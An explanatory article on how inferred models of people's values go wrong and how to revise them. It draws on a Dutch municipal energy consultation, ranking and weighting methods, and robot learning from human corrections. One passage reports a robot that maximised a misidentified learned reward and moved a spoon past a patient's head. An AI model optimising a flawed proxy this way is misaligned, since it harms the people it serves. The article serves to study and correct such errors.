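# Errors in inferred models of human values and how to revise them

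## What a model of someone's values contains and how it is inferred

An inferred value model is a description of what a person or group values, and in what order or degree, based on their choices and the reasons they give for them. Policy teams build such models when they consult residents and want to know why people favour an option as well as how many do. AI researchers build them because a system that acts on someone's behalf needs an account of what matters to that person, and people rarely supply one unprompted. A model can omit a value the person holds, rest on a misreading of what they wrote, or rank their values in an order they dispute.

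### Values and priorities

A value is a standard a person uses to justify opinions and actions, such as self-determination or cost-effectiveness. It applies more broadly than a preference for one option. For example, a villager's objection to wind turbines on a particular dyke is a preference, while the wish to keep the landscape intact is a value that will affect many later decisions.

*A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) treats values as abstract concepts that guide behaviour and whose meaning varies with context. One of its cases is uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday chores. A community of single mothers took fairness to mean balanced give and take, so that nobody could keep asking for help without offering any. That meaning did not suit a community of volunteers who support older people, because the older members mostly ask for help and seldom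 volunteer. There, fairness came to mean dividing the work evenly among the helpers, so a model that records only the word "fairness" would represent the two communities as agreeing.

Priorities are the relative importance of the values. Analysts write them as numbers or as a ranking. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose list of basic human values many researchers use, had people rate each value from −1 (opposed to it) through 0 (unimportant) up to 7. Osman and d'Inverno note that people may find it easier to rank values than to give numbers, but a ranking leaves out how much more important one value is than another.

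### Why neither questionnaires nor choices are enough

Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) argue in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* that asking people directly about their priorities often produces incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not match their real behaviour. General questionnaires also leave out the decision at hand, even though priorities depend on it. Someone who generally puts freedom above safety may reverse the two during a pandemic.

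Even people who have just made a series of concrete decisions struggle to describe how they made them. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports on interviews about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Most participants liked the idea of weighting each feature of a patient but could give only relative weights, not precise ones. Many also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend.

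Inferring values from people's choices avoids relying on hypothetical answers, but the same choice can reflect different values. In an example from *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024), someone who installs solar panels may care about sustainability, saving money, both, or neither. The paper also cites a 2018 result by Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong that, without further assumptions, an observer cannot recover both a person's preferences and their degree of rationality from behaviour. For example, a household that overpays for panels may care a great deal about the climate, or may have misread the price quote. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes the general complaint that models of preference capture "the what of a choice, not the why".

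*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a study of social preferences, concludes instead that an analyst can recover the values behind a choice from the choice itself, in fine detail and with calibrated uncertainty. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because research on social preferences typically uses games in which the experimenter fixes the payoffs, so the analyst knows beforehand what each option does for each player. Nobody has that information for a municipal energy policy, where people disagree about what an option would do as well as about how much they care.

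Researchers are therefore interested in justifications, the reasons people state for their choices. Liscio and colleagues take from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler the idea that valuing is "deliberatively consequential". A person who values privacy will treat effects on privacy as reasons when deciding, so those reasons should appear when the person explains the decision. This assumption is contestable. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that moral choices come from intuition and not from reasoning, in which case a justification may be made up afterwards. Liscio and colleagues do not try to refute Haidt. They say that they are modelling valuing only as a deliberative process that can support public participation, not how individuals reach moral decisions.

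### The energy survey in Súdwest-Fryslân

Few datasets contain both choices and justifications from the same people. One comes from Súdwest-Fryslân, a municipality in the north of the Netherlands that wanted to shape its energy policy with residents and avoid the public resistance that earlier sustainable energy projects had met. Between 10 April and 3 May 2020, 1,376 people took part in an online consultation that used a format called Participatory Value Evaluation. According to TU Delft, whose researchers ran the consultation, participants divided 100 points among six options for future energy policy. They could then explain in writing why they had given points to an option.

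| Option | Average points |
|---|---|
| o1: The municipality takes the lead and relieves residents of the work | 29.05 |
| o2: Residents do it themselves | 21.72 |
| o3: The market decides | 9.39 |
| o4: Large-scale generation in a small number of places | 15.01 |
| o5: Storage, with the municipality as the battery of the Netherlands | 12.96 |
| o6: The municipality becomes a major energy supplier for the Netherlands | 4.71 |

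The averages add up to about 93, so some participants apparently left points unspent. None of the six options was a concrete plan. Spruit and Mouter (2020), in *1376 inwoners van Súdwest-Fryslân over het toekomstige energiebeleid van hun gemeente*, the Dutch report on the results, explain that the organisers designed the options to provoke reactions. Of the 1,376 participants, 876 wrote a total of 3,229 justifications. The other 500 only allocated points, so any estimate of their values has to come from their choices alone.

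### Identification: drawing up the value list

*Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence* (Liscio, 2024) divides value inference into three steps: identification, classification and estimation. Identification produces a list of values from what people wrote about a decision. The model can represent only the values on this list, so the later steps leave out any others.

In Súdwest-Fryslân, four annotators read the justifications, marked keywords related to values, and agreed on 18 values after a round of consolidation. Every step involved judgement. One of the 18 covers remarks supporting or opposing the market, which Spruit and Mouter concede is not really a value, but they kept it because it came up so often. To keep their analysis manageable, Liscio and colleagues then cut the list to values with at least 250 mentions. "Necessity" had 431, but they dropped it as badly formulated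 and not comparable with the rest, which left five values.

| Value | Meaning in the survey | Mentions |
|---|---|---|
| v1: Cost-effectiveness | Money well spent, a profitable project, no waste, costs not too high | 509 |
| v2: Nature and landscape | Nature and surroundings matter, above all the Frisian landscape and an open horizon | 433 |
| v3: Leadership | Clarity and control over the energy system, often through an organisation that takes charge | 458 |
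| v4: Cooperation | Residents, groups and organisations work together on a goal | 307 |
| v5: Self-determination | Residents can make their own decisions on renewable energy and carry them out | 391 |

The cut to five values excluded a fair distribution of benefits and burdens, which had 185 mentions. Yet Spruit and Mouter report that 14% of the participants who wrote about their worries raised it, and they made it one of their six main conclusions. A model with only these five values cannot represent anyone's concern for it.

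Liscio also tested a more systematic procedure, Axies, on the same survey. Each annotator first works alone while software selects opinions that differ as much as possible from those already shown, so the annotator sees a wide range without reading many. The annotator notes the value behind each opinion and stops when new opinions no longer change the list. The group then merges its lists pair by pair, starting with the two most similar values. Two groups of three people produced lists of 14 and 13 values. Liscio concludes from a test with crowd workers that the outcome does not depend on who applies the method. However, the names in the two lists differ noticeably. One list has "energy independence" and the other has "free market economy", and neither includes cost-effectiveness by name, although it was the most frequent value in the original annotation.

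Language models can now produce candidates for a list directly. *From Weights to Words* (2026) gives a model two options and prompts it to imagine a large and diverse group choosing between them, then give several distinct reasons for preferring each. Every reason must be a taste or priority that would also apply to other choices. This is fast, but the reasons come from how a model imagines people, so someone still has to check them against what the actual people wrote.

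### Classification: labelling the justifications

Classification uses the value list and the justifications to produce value labels, which record the values each justification expresses. A justification can have several labels or none. For example, a resident who supported large-scale generation in a few places wrote that it was the most efficient solution and spoiled the horizon least. Spruit and Mouter use the remark as an example of cost-effectiveness, but it would be an equally good example of landscape.

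People can assign the labels by hand, as the annotators did here, train a classifier on hand-labelled examples, or write instructions for a language model. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) uses the last method. Its prompt tells the model to list the one to five most important principles that a text's author endorses, in order of importance to the author's final position, and to support each with the shortest passage that does so. It also tells the model not to code views that the author only mentions or quotes, or fully rejects. The prompt does not supply a fixed list of values, so in effect the model identifies and classifies them in one step. This allows it to report unexpected values, but somebody must then decide which differently worded principles are the same value.

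The warning about rejected views also matters in Súdwest-Fryslân. Liscio and colleagues state that the annotators labelled a value only where it supported the choice. Yet Spruit and Mouter's examples of cost-effectiveness under the storage option include a remark that storage is too early and too expensive, with a very poor payback time. The remark is about cost-effectiveness, but it counts against storage.

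### Estimation: from points to a ranking

Estimation infers a person's priorities from their choices and the value labels on their own justifications. The simplest version, which Liscio and colleagues call method C, uses only the choices. It still needs a way to link options to values, so it uses a value-option matrix, a table of ones and zeros that records which values count in favour of which options for a given person.

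Liscio and colleagues start by giving everyone the same matrix, because they don't yet know each individual's. They enter a 1 for a value and an option if at least 20 justifications for that option, across all participants, were labelled with that value. The table shows this matrix, with the number of labels in brackets.

| | o1 | o2 | o3 | o4 | o5 | o6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1: Cost-effectiveness | 1 (90) | 1 (85) | 1 (102) | 1 (85) | 1 (89) | 1 (58) |
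| v2: Nature and landscape | 1 (50) | 1 (29) | 0 (11) | 1 (269) | 1 (27) | 1 (47) |
| v3: Leadership | 1 (349) | 1 (40) | 1 (42) | 0 (13) | 0 (11) | 0 (3) |
| v4: Cooperation | 1 (80) | 1 (131) | 1 (35) | 0 (17) | 0 (13) | 1 (31) |
| v5: Self-determination | 1 (35) | 1 (305) | 0 (7) | 0 (8) | 1 (20) | 0 (16) |

Method C assumes that a person's choices line up completely with the person's values. Each value then scores the sum of the points that the person gave to the options it supports. In matrix notation, U = VO × C, where VO is the matrix, C the column of points and U the column of scores. Take a participant who gives the six options 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points:

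- v1: 10 + 20 + 30 + 20 + 0 + 20 = 100
- v2: 10 + 20 + 20 + 0 + 20 = 70
- v3: 10 + 20 + 30 = 60
- v4: 10 + 20 + 30 + 20 = 80
- v5: 10 + 20 + 0 = 30

Sorting the scores gives the order v1, v4, v2, v3, v5: cost-effectiveness first, then cooperation, landscape, leadership and self-determination.

The matrix itself determines much of the ranking. The row for cost-effectiveness contains only ones, so its score always equals the total number of points the person distributed, and no other value can score higher. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that method C therefore ranks cost-effectiveness first, or tied for first, for every participant. The columns for o1 and o2 also contain only ones, so points given to those options raise all five scores equally and cannot affect the order. Someone who put every point on o1 and o2 would end up with a five-way tie. On average, participants gave these two options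 more than half of their points.

The threshold also affects the scores. Cooperation has 17 labels under o4, three short of the 20 needed for a 1. With three more, the participant above would have scored 100 on cooperation instead of 80, level with cost-effectiveness, without changing any choices. Method C also ignores how far a count exceeds the threshold, so the 349 mentions of leadership under o1 count the same as the 50 mentions of landscape. The method can still serve as a baseline, but the ranking it produces for a participant depends partly on the other participants.

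### Priorities as numerical weights

The other common form of priorities is a set of weights, which the analyst fits to a series of choices between two options. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, 60 times in each session. Eight features described every patient, among them the number of dependent children, the years of life the transplant would add, and the time already spent on the waiting list. Their model, which statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model, sets

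ln [P(choose A) / P(choose B)] = Σ w_F × (A_F − B_F)

A_F and B_F are the two patients' values on feature F, w_F is the weight this person puts on that feature, and the sum runs over all eight features. Solving for the probability gives the logistic function, P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s is the sum on the right. Logistic regression then finds the weights that make the person's choices most probable.

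Suppose someone's weights are 0.5 per dependent child and 0.1 per year of life gained. Patient A has two more children, patient B would gain five more years, and they are otherwise alike. Then s = 0.5 × 2 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and the model gives A a 62% chance of being chosen. Doubling both weights raises that to 73%. The ratio between the weights is unchanged, so the trade-off between children and years is the same, but the person now follows it more consistently. Multiplying all weights by the same positive number leaves every ranking of options unchanged. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *The End Justifies the Mean* to put all scoring rules on one scale.

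A fitted model of this kind gives a prediction for every new pair of options, so an analyst can test it on choices that were not used to fit it. Method C provides no such predictions. Being able to test the model does not settle what its weights mean. The eight features serve as the list of values, and a high weight on dependent children might reflect concern for the children or a view about which patients are useful to society. Choices alone cannot distinguish these explanations unless the options differ in some feature that separates the two.

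To describe a group, analysts can fit a model for each person and then combine the models. The default is to take the arithmetic mean of the weights. Baharav and colleagues prove that this mean can ignore a minority entirely, because it reproduces the larger group's ranking when two groups hold exactly opposite weights.

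## How to find out which part of the model is wrong

A person who reads an inferred model of her values can often tell that it is wrong, but not where the mistake arose, because she sees only a ranking. The analyst has to trace the mistake to the value list, the value labels or the estimated priorities, since each needs a different fix.

### Three errors and three repairs

Liscio sorts the errors with the help of Amber, an invented citizen. Policy makers are drafting COVID-19 rules and hold an online consultation, where residents, healthcare providers, transit authorities and small businesses discuss proposals and vote on them. Software infers each participant's values from their comments and votes, then checks the result with them. Amber's model can be wrong in three ways:

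- The value list leaves out something that matters to her. The repair is re-identification, which means revising the list.
- An annotator or classifier misinterpreted her justifications. The repair is reclassification, which means revising the labels on her justifications or the classifier that assigns them.
- She disputes the estimated priorities. The repair is re-estimation, which means computing the priorities again from her choices and labels.

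Liscio doesn't specify what Amber values, but a real consultation can supply examples. Two groups of annotators applied Axies to Dutch residents' comments on lifting lockdown measures. One group's list included "care" and "nuclear family", while the other group's nine values included neither but did include "mental health" and "belonging to a group".

Suppose Amber wants nursing homes to allow visits because she looks after her mother. The nine-value list has no entry for her reason. The other list includes "care", but a classifier might still label her comment "enjoyment". Even if it correctly chooses "care", the estimate of her values might rank care below economic prosperity because of her votes on other proposals.

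In an earlier version of the example, Liscio and colleagues (2023) started the check only when Amber's estimated values differed noticeably from society's. This is a poor way to find errors because it flags people with unusual values even when their models are right, and misses anyone whose model is wrong but resembles the majority's. The later version checks every participant.

Two other causes of trouble are not among the three errors. Amber may have written too little for anyone to infer much, in which case Liscio suggests asking her to justify a particular vote. The value-option matrix may also link the wrong values to a proposal. The analyst uses the matrix only when computing priorities from choices, so correcting it counts here as re-estimation.

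### How one error passes for another

A missing value can look like a misread justification. A classifier can assign only the labels on its list, so a remark about an absent value often ends up under the nearest one, where the label can seem plausible. Liscio's experiments contain some evidence of this. Crowd workers labelled the same 100 comments with each group's list, and every value in one list shared at least some comments with a value in the other. In the energy survey, for example, "planning for rainy days" overlapped with "technical reliability".

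The format of the task can make this worse. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) tests language models on 1,000 short Russian texts. For each text, a model must name one primary value from Schwartz's ten and two alternatives, so a text about a value outside the ten would still get three labels.

In Súdwest-Fryslân, a justification could have no label, so a value missing from the model could also leave a blank. The annotators assigned 4,433 labels across 18 values, and 2,335 of them (53%) belong to the 13 values that the five-value model omits. A resident whose justification is blank in that model may therefore still have given a reason.

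A missing value can also look like a wrong priority. Suppose a resident gives 40 points to large-scale generation because the profits could be shared fairly. Fairness is not among the five values, so method C adds 40 points each to cost-effectiveness and landscape, the two values that the matrix links to that option. The resident then sees a ranking that exaggerates her concern for both. Adjusting those two scores would not help, because the model would still leave out fairness.

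The same thing happens with numerical weights. Suppose Amber's true weights are 0.6 for care and 0.2 for mental health, and that in every pair of proposals she has judged, the two values differ by the same amount, d. Her choices then depend on

0.6d + 0.2d = 0.8d

A model that omits care fits these choices equally well by giving mental health a weight of 0.8. In general, if the missing value changes by r points for every point of the visible one, the visible value's fitted weight becomes w_visible + r × w_missing. The error shows only when that ratio changes. For a proposal to reopen gyms, which adds one point of mental health and none of care, the model gives a 69% chance that she prefers it to no change, but the true figure is 55%. This is misspecification, a fault in the model's assumptions that no parameter setting can correct.

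A model can predict accurately and still have this kind of fault. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained models on more than 52,000 comparisons between simulated robot movements. In one task, a robot had to feed a patient. The learned model agreed with 97.6% of the test comparisons, yet a robot trained to maximise its score succeeded in only 60% of trials, against 99% for a robot trained on the true objective. In most of the examples the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the model learned to reward moving it further back, even past the patient's head. This happened even though the model had all the relevant information, and Tien and colleagues report that hiding relevant features can make such errors worse.

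Misread justifications also affect the estimated priorities, by an amount that depends on the method. Liscio and colleagues replaced the human labels in the energy survey with a classifier's and estimated everyone's ranking again, using a method that combines choices with justifications. On a scale from 0 to 20, which the last part of this section explains, the rankings moved by an average of 1.88, with a standard deviation of 2.88. Since a distance cannot be negative, a spread that large suggests that many rankings barely moved while some changed a lot. The classifier was trained on the same justifications, so new ones would probably produce larger shifts.

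When a classifier is used to compare groups, the distribution of its mistakes between the groups matters as well as their number. Suppose 100 farmers and 100 townspeople write one justification each, and 40 in each group mention the landscape. A classifier that misses 16 of the farmers' 40 and makes no other mistakes is 92% accurate, but the measured rates would be 24% for farmers and 40% for townspeople, even though the true rates are equal. If it missed eight in each group instead, both measured rates would be 32%, which is too low but correctly shows no difference between the groups.

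*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that systematic mistakes can bias later results even when accuracy is high. According to *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), those results are unbiased only if the labelling errors average zero for every combination of the characteristics under study. Different language models make different errors, so switching models can change the finding. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) distinguishes errors that change the size of a difference between groups from errors that reverse its direction. An analyst who sees only the final priorities could mistake any of these distortions for a real difference in values.

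### Tests that separate the causes

The table starts from what an analyst or participant would notice. One cause it lists is an underspecified feature, which the model represents but whose weight the data don't determine. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes asking new questions about such features when robots learn what people want.

| Symptom | Possible causes | Test that separates them | Repair |
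|---|---|---|---|
| The person says something important is missing | The list omits the value, or includes it under a name she doesn't recognise | Show her the whole list with definitions and ask whether any entry covers what she means | If none does, re-identification. If one does, reword it and check her labels |
| A justification has no label, or one its author rejects | Missing value, classifier error, or a value she mentioned only to dismiss it | Let her choose from the whole list, with "none of these" and "no value intended" as options | If she chooses "none of these", re-identification. Otherwise, reclassification |
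| She accepts the labels but disputes the order | Wrong weights, a matrix that doesn't fit her, an underspecified feature, or a missing value | Ask whether anything off the list affected her choices. If not, offer choices that set the disputed values against each other | Re-identification if something was missing. Otherwise, re-estimation |
| Her choices and justifications imply different orders | Misread or very short justifications, a matrix that doesn't fit her, or a real conflict | Confirm the labels with her and compute both rankings again | Reclassification if the conflict disappears. More justifications if she cited few values. Otherwise, re-estimation |
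| One value comes first for nearly everyone | A matrix row full of ones, an overused label, a missing value that accompanies it, or a priority people really share | Inspect the row and read a sample of justifications with that label | Correct whichever part is at fault. If none is, keep the result |
| The model predicts her choices but she rejects its explanation | Two values rise and fall together in the options she saw | Offer options in which only one of them changes | Re-estimation, after re-identification if one of the two was off the list |

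A review of labels must also check for missing ones. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), two reviewers checked the value tags that a classifier had given to 1,119 sentences about clinical cases. Each accepted the tags on about 86% of the sentences. They judged only whether the tags they saw were justified, so their figures do not measure how often the classifier missed a value. Amber should therefore also see the unlabeled justifications, and be able to add labels as well as reject them.

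### Why to check the list first, then the labels, then the priorities

Changing the list of values forces the analyst to redo every later step. If the fair distribution of benefits and burdens were added to the five-value model of Súdwest-Fryslân, the analyst would have to check all 3,229 justifications for the new value, since some that now count as cost-effectiveness may be about fairness. The matrix would need a sixth row, and all 1,376 participants would need new rankings. Revising a label changes the priorities but not the list, and revising the priorities changes neither the list nor the labels. An analyst who adjusts the priorities first may therefore have to redo them after the next correction. Worse, the adjusted weights may hide the symptom of a missing value by making another value a more convincing substitute for it.

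Developers have a practical way to test each step before fully repairing it. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied a system that captions images in three steps. It detects words for what is in the picture, writes candidate sentences, and ranks them to choose a caption. The researchers paid people to correct one step's output by hand, ran the rest of the system on the corrected output, and had others rate the new captions.

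| Step corrected by hand | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Words detected | 68.0% |
| Candidate sentences | 59.3% |
| Final ranking | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

An analyst can do the same for Amber. She corrects the labels on her own comments, and the analyst recomputes the ranking of her priorities without retraining the classifier. If she accepts the new ranking, the wrong labels probably caused the error. If the ranking hardly changes, the analyst should check other parts of the model.

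Correcting the final ranking helped most, although the system's designers had expected the word detector to matter more. Starting with the list still makes sense, because reordering can't help when the list contains no good option. For 19.2% of the images, most of the people asked to pick a better caption found no good one among the ten candidates. Re-estimation has the same limit, because it can only reorder values that are already on the list. The reason for this order of checks is to avoid wasted work and catch faults that later steps cannot repair, wherever most of the errors turn out to be.

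Nushi and colleagues also found that correcting an early step can make the final result worse. In one case, people removed a wrong word from the list for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. The sentence generator assigned a low probability to a bear wearing glasses and produced a caption about a person instead. Method C can have a similar problem. If a newly added value has fewer than 20 labels under every option, its matrix row contains only zeros, so the value ranks last or ties for last, even for the people who asked for it. The analyst should therefore judge a new list only after updating the labels, the matrix and the priorities.

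Checking in this order doesn't require three separate interviews. When Amber objects to a label, offering her the whole list, with "none of these" as an option, tests the list and the label at once.

### Measuring a conflict between choices and justifications

A choice-justification conflict arises when a person's choices imply a different ranking of values than her justifications do. Liscio and colleagues measure the conflict as the Kemeny distance between the two rankings. They use method C to get the choice ranking, and they get the justification ranking by sorting the values by how many of her justifications cite each one.

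The distance compares the rankings one pair of values at a time:

d(R, S) = Σ |r_ab − s_ab|

The sum covers each pair of values a and b once. The term r_ab is 1 if ranking R puts a above b, −1 if it puts b above a, and 0 if they tie. The term s_ab does the same for ranking S. A pair adds 0 if the rankings agree, 1 if only one of them has a tie, and 2 if they put the values in opposite orders (Kawashima and Sukegawa, 2026, *Condorcet-type properties of the linear ordering problem with ties*). The maximum distance for n values is n(n − 1). Adding a sixth value to a list of five raises the maximum from 20 to 30, so distances from before and after a list revision are not directly comparable.

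In the method C example, the participant's choices imply the order v1, v4, v2, v3, v5. If she wrote only two justifications, one for option 3 citing leadership (v3) and one for option 4 citing nature and landscape (v2), then v2 and v3 tie for first place in her justification ranking, and v1, v4 and v5 tie below them.

| Pair | Order from choices | Order from justifications | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
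| v1, v2 | v1 above v2 | v2 above v1 | 2 |
| v1, v3 | v1 above v3 | v3 above v1 | 2 |
| v1, v4 | v1 above v4 | tie | 1 |
| v1, v5 | v1 above v5 | tie | 1 |
| v2, v3 | v2 above v3 | tie | 1 |
| v2, v4 | v4 above v2 | v2 above v4 | 2 |
| v2, v5 | v2 above v5 | v2 above v5 | 0 |
| v3, v4 | v4 above v3 | v3 above v4 | 2 |
| v3, v5 | v3 above v5 | v3 above v5 | 0 |
| v4, v5 | v4 above v5 | tie | 1 |
| Total | | | 12 |

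Liscio and colleagues report an average distance of 8.0 in the survey, with a standard deviation of 3.5, so a distance of 12 is high but not extraordinary. The average is not much below the 10 expected by chance. If the choice ranking were random and had no ties, each of the ten pairs would add an average of 1 to its distance from any justification ranking.

A distance of 12 does not show why the rankings differ. Liscio and colleagues say the cause may be a mistake in the estimation, such as a misread justification, or a real inconsistency, such as a gap between the values a person professes and what she does. If the participant's comment on option 4 was really about cost, its label should have been v1, and correcting it reduces the distance from 12 to 8. But the label could equally be right and the shared matrix wrong about her, since it counts every point she gave toward cost-effectiveness,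 although she never mentioned it. She may also have chosen for one reason and written down another.

Short justifications inflate the distance because the values a person leaves out are all tied, and each tied pair adds 1 if her choices rank one value above the other. If her choices rank all five values without ties, she gets a distance of 10 by citing none of them and 6 by citing only the value her choices put first, even though that citation agrees with her choices. A justification ranking has no ties only if each value has a different number of labels, which takes at least ten labels (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4). The 876 people who wrote justifications received an average of 2.4 of these labels. When Liscio and colleagues used the distance to decide whom to question first, it tended to select people who had written little.

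A low distance can also be misleading. If a participant puts all her points on options 1 and 2 and her justifications cite none of the five values, both rankings are five-way ties. The distance is 0 even though neither ranking contains information about her priorities.

Part of the problem is that counting citations treats silence as low priority. *A New Correlation Coefficient for Comparing and Aggregating Non-strict and Incomplete Rankings* (Yoo, Escobedo and Skolfield, 2018) distinguishes items that a person ranks equally from items she has not ranked at all. One alternative it describes, the projected distance, compares only items that appear in both rankings. For the participant above, that leaves a single pair, v2 and v3, which adds 1 out of a possible 2. This avoids assigning a low priority to values she didn't mention, but it also discards nearly all the evidence of a conflict. Her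 silence about cost-effectiveness is informative if valuing something means citing it as a reason, but not if she was merely in a hurry. An analyst can report both distances along with the number of values cited, and ask her about the missing ones before changing her priorities in the model.

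## Detecting a missing value and adding it

An inferred value model has scores and weights only for the values on its list, so its results never directly show that a value is missing. An analyst can look for an omission by checking how well the whole list explains a person's behaviour, or by looking in people's writing for reasons the list doesn't cover. The behavioural check comes mainly from robotics, where robots that learn from people's corrections have the same problem.

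### Checking whether any weights fit

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm away from her body. The robot can represent the arm's distance from the table but not its distance from a person. Her push also changes the arm's height, so the robot learns to keep the arm closer to the table, which she didn't want. The robot changed the weight of a value it already had when it needed to add distance from people as a new value.

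Keeping track of uncertainty about the weights doesn't prevent this, because the calculation only compares sets of weights with each other and never tests whether any of them is right. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, add a second unknown, a confidence level β, which the robot estimates along with the weights θ:

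P(u | θ, β) = e^(−β × C_θ(u)) / Σ e^(−β × C_θ(u′))

Here u is the person's action, C_θ(u) is its cost under the weights θ, and the sum runs over every action the person could have taken (an integral, if the actions are continuous). At β = 0, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the person becomes more likely to take the lowest-cost action. For example, if there are two possible actions and their costs differ by 1, β = 3 gives the lower-cost one a 95% chance.

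After each input, the robot updates the probability of every combination of θ and β. If the person's action makes sense under some weights θ, the probability concentrates on those weights and a high β. If the action looks wasteful under all of them, the probability spreads across the weights at low values of β. The robot can flag the input when the most probable β is below a chosen threshold for every θ. It can then stop and ask, or ignore the input and carry on.

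Doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling β, so Bobu and colleagues fix the length of θ at 1. This suggests a similar check for an analyst who fits weights to choices between two options, as in the kidney study. If the values are on comparable scales, the length of the fitted weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) can be used in place of β. Suppose Amber judges 40 pairs of proposals only by how they affect care, which is not on the list of values and varies independently of those that are. The fitted weights will then be close to zero, and the model will give each proposal about a 50% chance of being chosen. Careless answers could produce the same result, but if she answers repeated questions consistently, that is evidence against carelessness.

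### Learning less from a correction the model can't explain

Comparing every combination of θ and β takes too long while a robot is moving. For physical corrections, Bobu and colleagues estimate β from the person's effort instead:

β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

In this formula, u is the person's push, and u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight on effort in the model.

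Suppose a push is two-dimensional, λ = 1, and only downward force changes the distance to the table. A push of 3 units down and 1 sideways has a squared length of 10. Pushing 3 units straight down would have had the same effect on the distance, with a squared length of 9. The difference is 1, so β̂ = 2 / (2 × 1) = 1. A push of 1 unit down and 3 sideways also has a squared length of 10, but 1 unit down would have been enough. The difference of 9 is effort that served some purpose the robot can't represent, and it gives β̂ = 2 / (2 × 9) ≈ 0.11.

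The robot then converts β̂ into a probability p that its features explain the correction, and scales its learning accordingly:

new θ = old θ − α × p × (Φ_corrected − Φ_planned)

Φ stands for the feature totals of the corrected and planned movements, and α sets the size of the step. This is the standard update at p = 1, and the weights don't change at p = 0. To calibrate p, Bobu and colleagues told 12 people which feature to correct and recorded their corrections, so they knew which corrections the robot's features could explain. The corrections that the features could explain had a significantly higher β̂ than the others (p-value = 0.0017).

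In a further study, another 12 people corrected a robot in four tasks. The robot carried a cup either too high or at the wrong angle, and in half the tasks it lacked the feature they were correcting. In those tasks, a robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the intended movement than one that learned fully from every correction (p = 0.001). When the robot had the relevant feature, the two performed about equally well. Participants also reported less unwanted learning from the robot that estimated β, but they did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted, which is unsurprising because ignoring a correction does not add the missing feature.

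### When a wrong list still fits

Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide the arm through a whole task, moving a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table with a laptop on it. The robot's three features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

| Instruction to participants | On the robot's list? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High confidence in the right weights for 10 of 12 demonstrations |
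| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low confidence in all weights |
| Keep the cup away from your body, from a different starting position | No | High confidence in "avoid the laptop" where a movement happened to do both, low confidence otherwise |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from a single demonstration, right weights from all 12 together |

The changed starting position has the same effect as Amber's proposals that always affected care and mental health together, so no warning appears. The table task produced the opposite error. The robot measured closeness by adding up the distance to the table at every moment, so the ideal movement was to drop to the table at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually. Their behaviour looked noisy even though the right feature was on the list, so a poorly defined feature can be mistaken for a missing one.

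Bobu and colleagues concede that a flexible model can often explain an input reasonably well even when it lacks what the person cares about. The model then treats the remaining mismatch as slight noise. Only many varied inputs can expose the omission, because one wrong explanation is unlikely to fit them all. The researchers' method also can't distinguish wrong features from a wrong formula for how people choose. These limits mean that each value added to a list makes the next omission harder to detect from choices alone.

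### Signs in what people write

The point allocations in the Súdwest-Fryslân survey are of little use for this check, because each participant allocated points only once and method C assumes that the points match the person's values. The justifications are more useful.

A single justification that fits no label is weak evidence of a missing value, because the writer may not have expressed a value at all. An analyst learns more by reading a random sample of the unlabelled justifications and looking for a shared reason.

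A large "other" category should be treated the same way. Liscio used a collection of tweets that annotators had sorted into ten moral categories or "nonmoral". The "nonmoral" label covered 27% of the tweets about Hurricane Sandy and 68% of those about protests in Baltimore. It includes announcements, such as a notice that the police would give an update, but also every tweet on which no label had a majority. A high count may therefore reflect factual text, disagreement between annotators or a gap in the list. Separate labels for "no value", "a value not listed" and "annotators disagree" would distinguish these cases from the start.

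When many people raise the same objection, it is less likely to be explained by an isolated misreading. The analyst should count people as well as remarks, because one person can make several. In Súdwest-Fryslân, the 876 people who wrote justifications averaged nearly four each. Any threshold also needs a reason. *Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose features of a set of texts and keeps those present in at least 5% of them. In Súdwest-Fryslân, that threshold would be about 160 justifications, which is low enough to have kept the fair distribution of benefits and burdens on the list.

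A threshold makes sense for a list that everyone shares, but in a model of one person's values, a single clear objection is reason enough to add a value, however few others hold it. Some influences never appear in people's justifications, such as the length of an answer when a survey asks people to choose between two answers.

### How Axies builds a list

Once there is good evidence that a value is missing, re-identification can begin. *What values should an agent align with?* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2022) describes the Axies procedure in detail. Axies breaks the abstract task of naming a community's values into judgements about one opinion at a time. For example, one participant in the Dutch COVID-19 consultation supported visits to nursing homes because "loneliness and isolation are a bigger killer than Corona", which implies the value of mental health without naming it.

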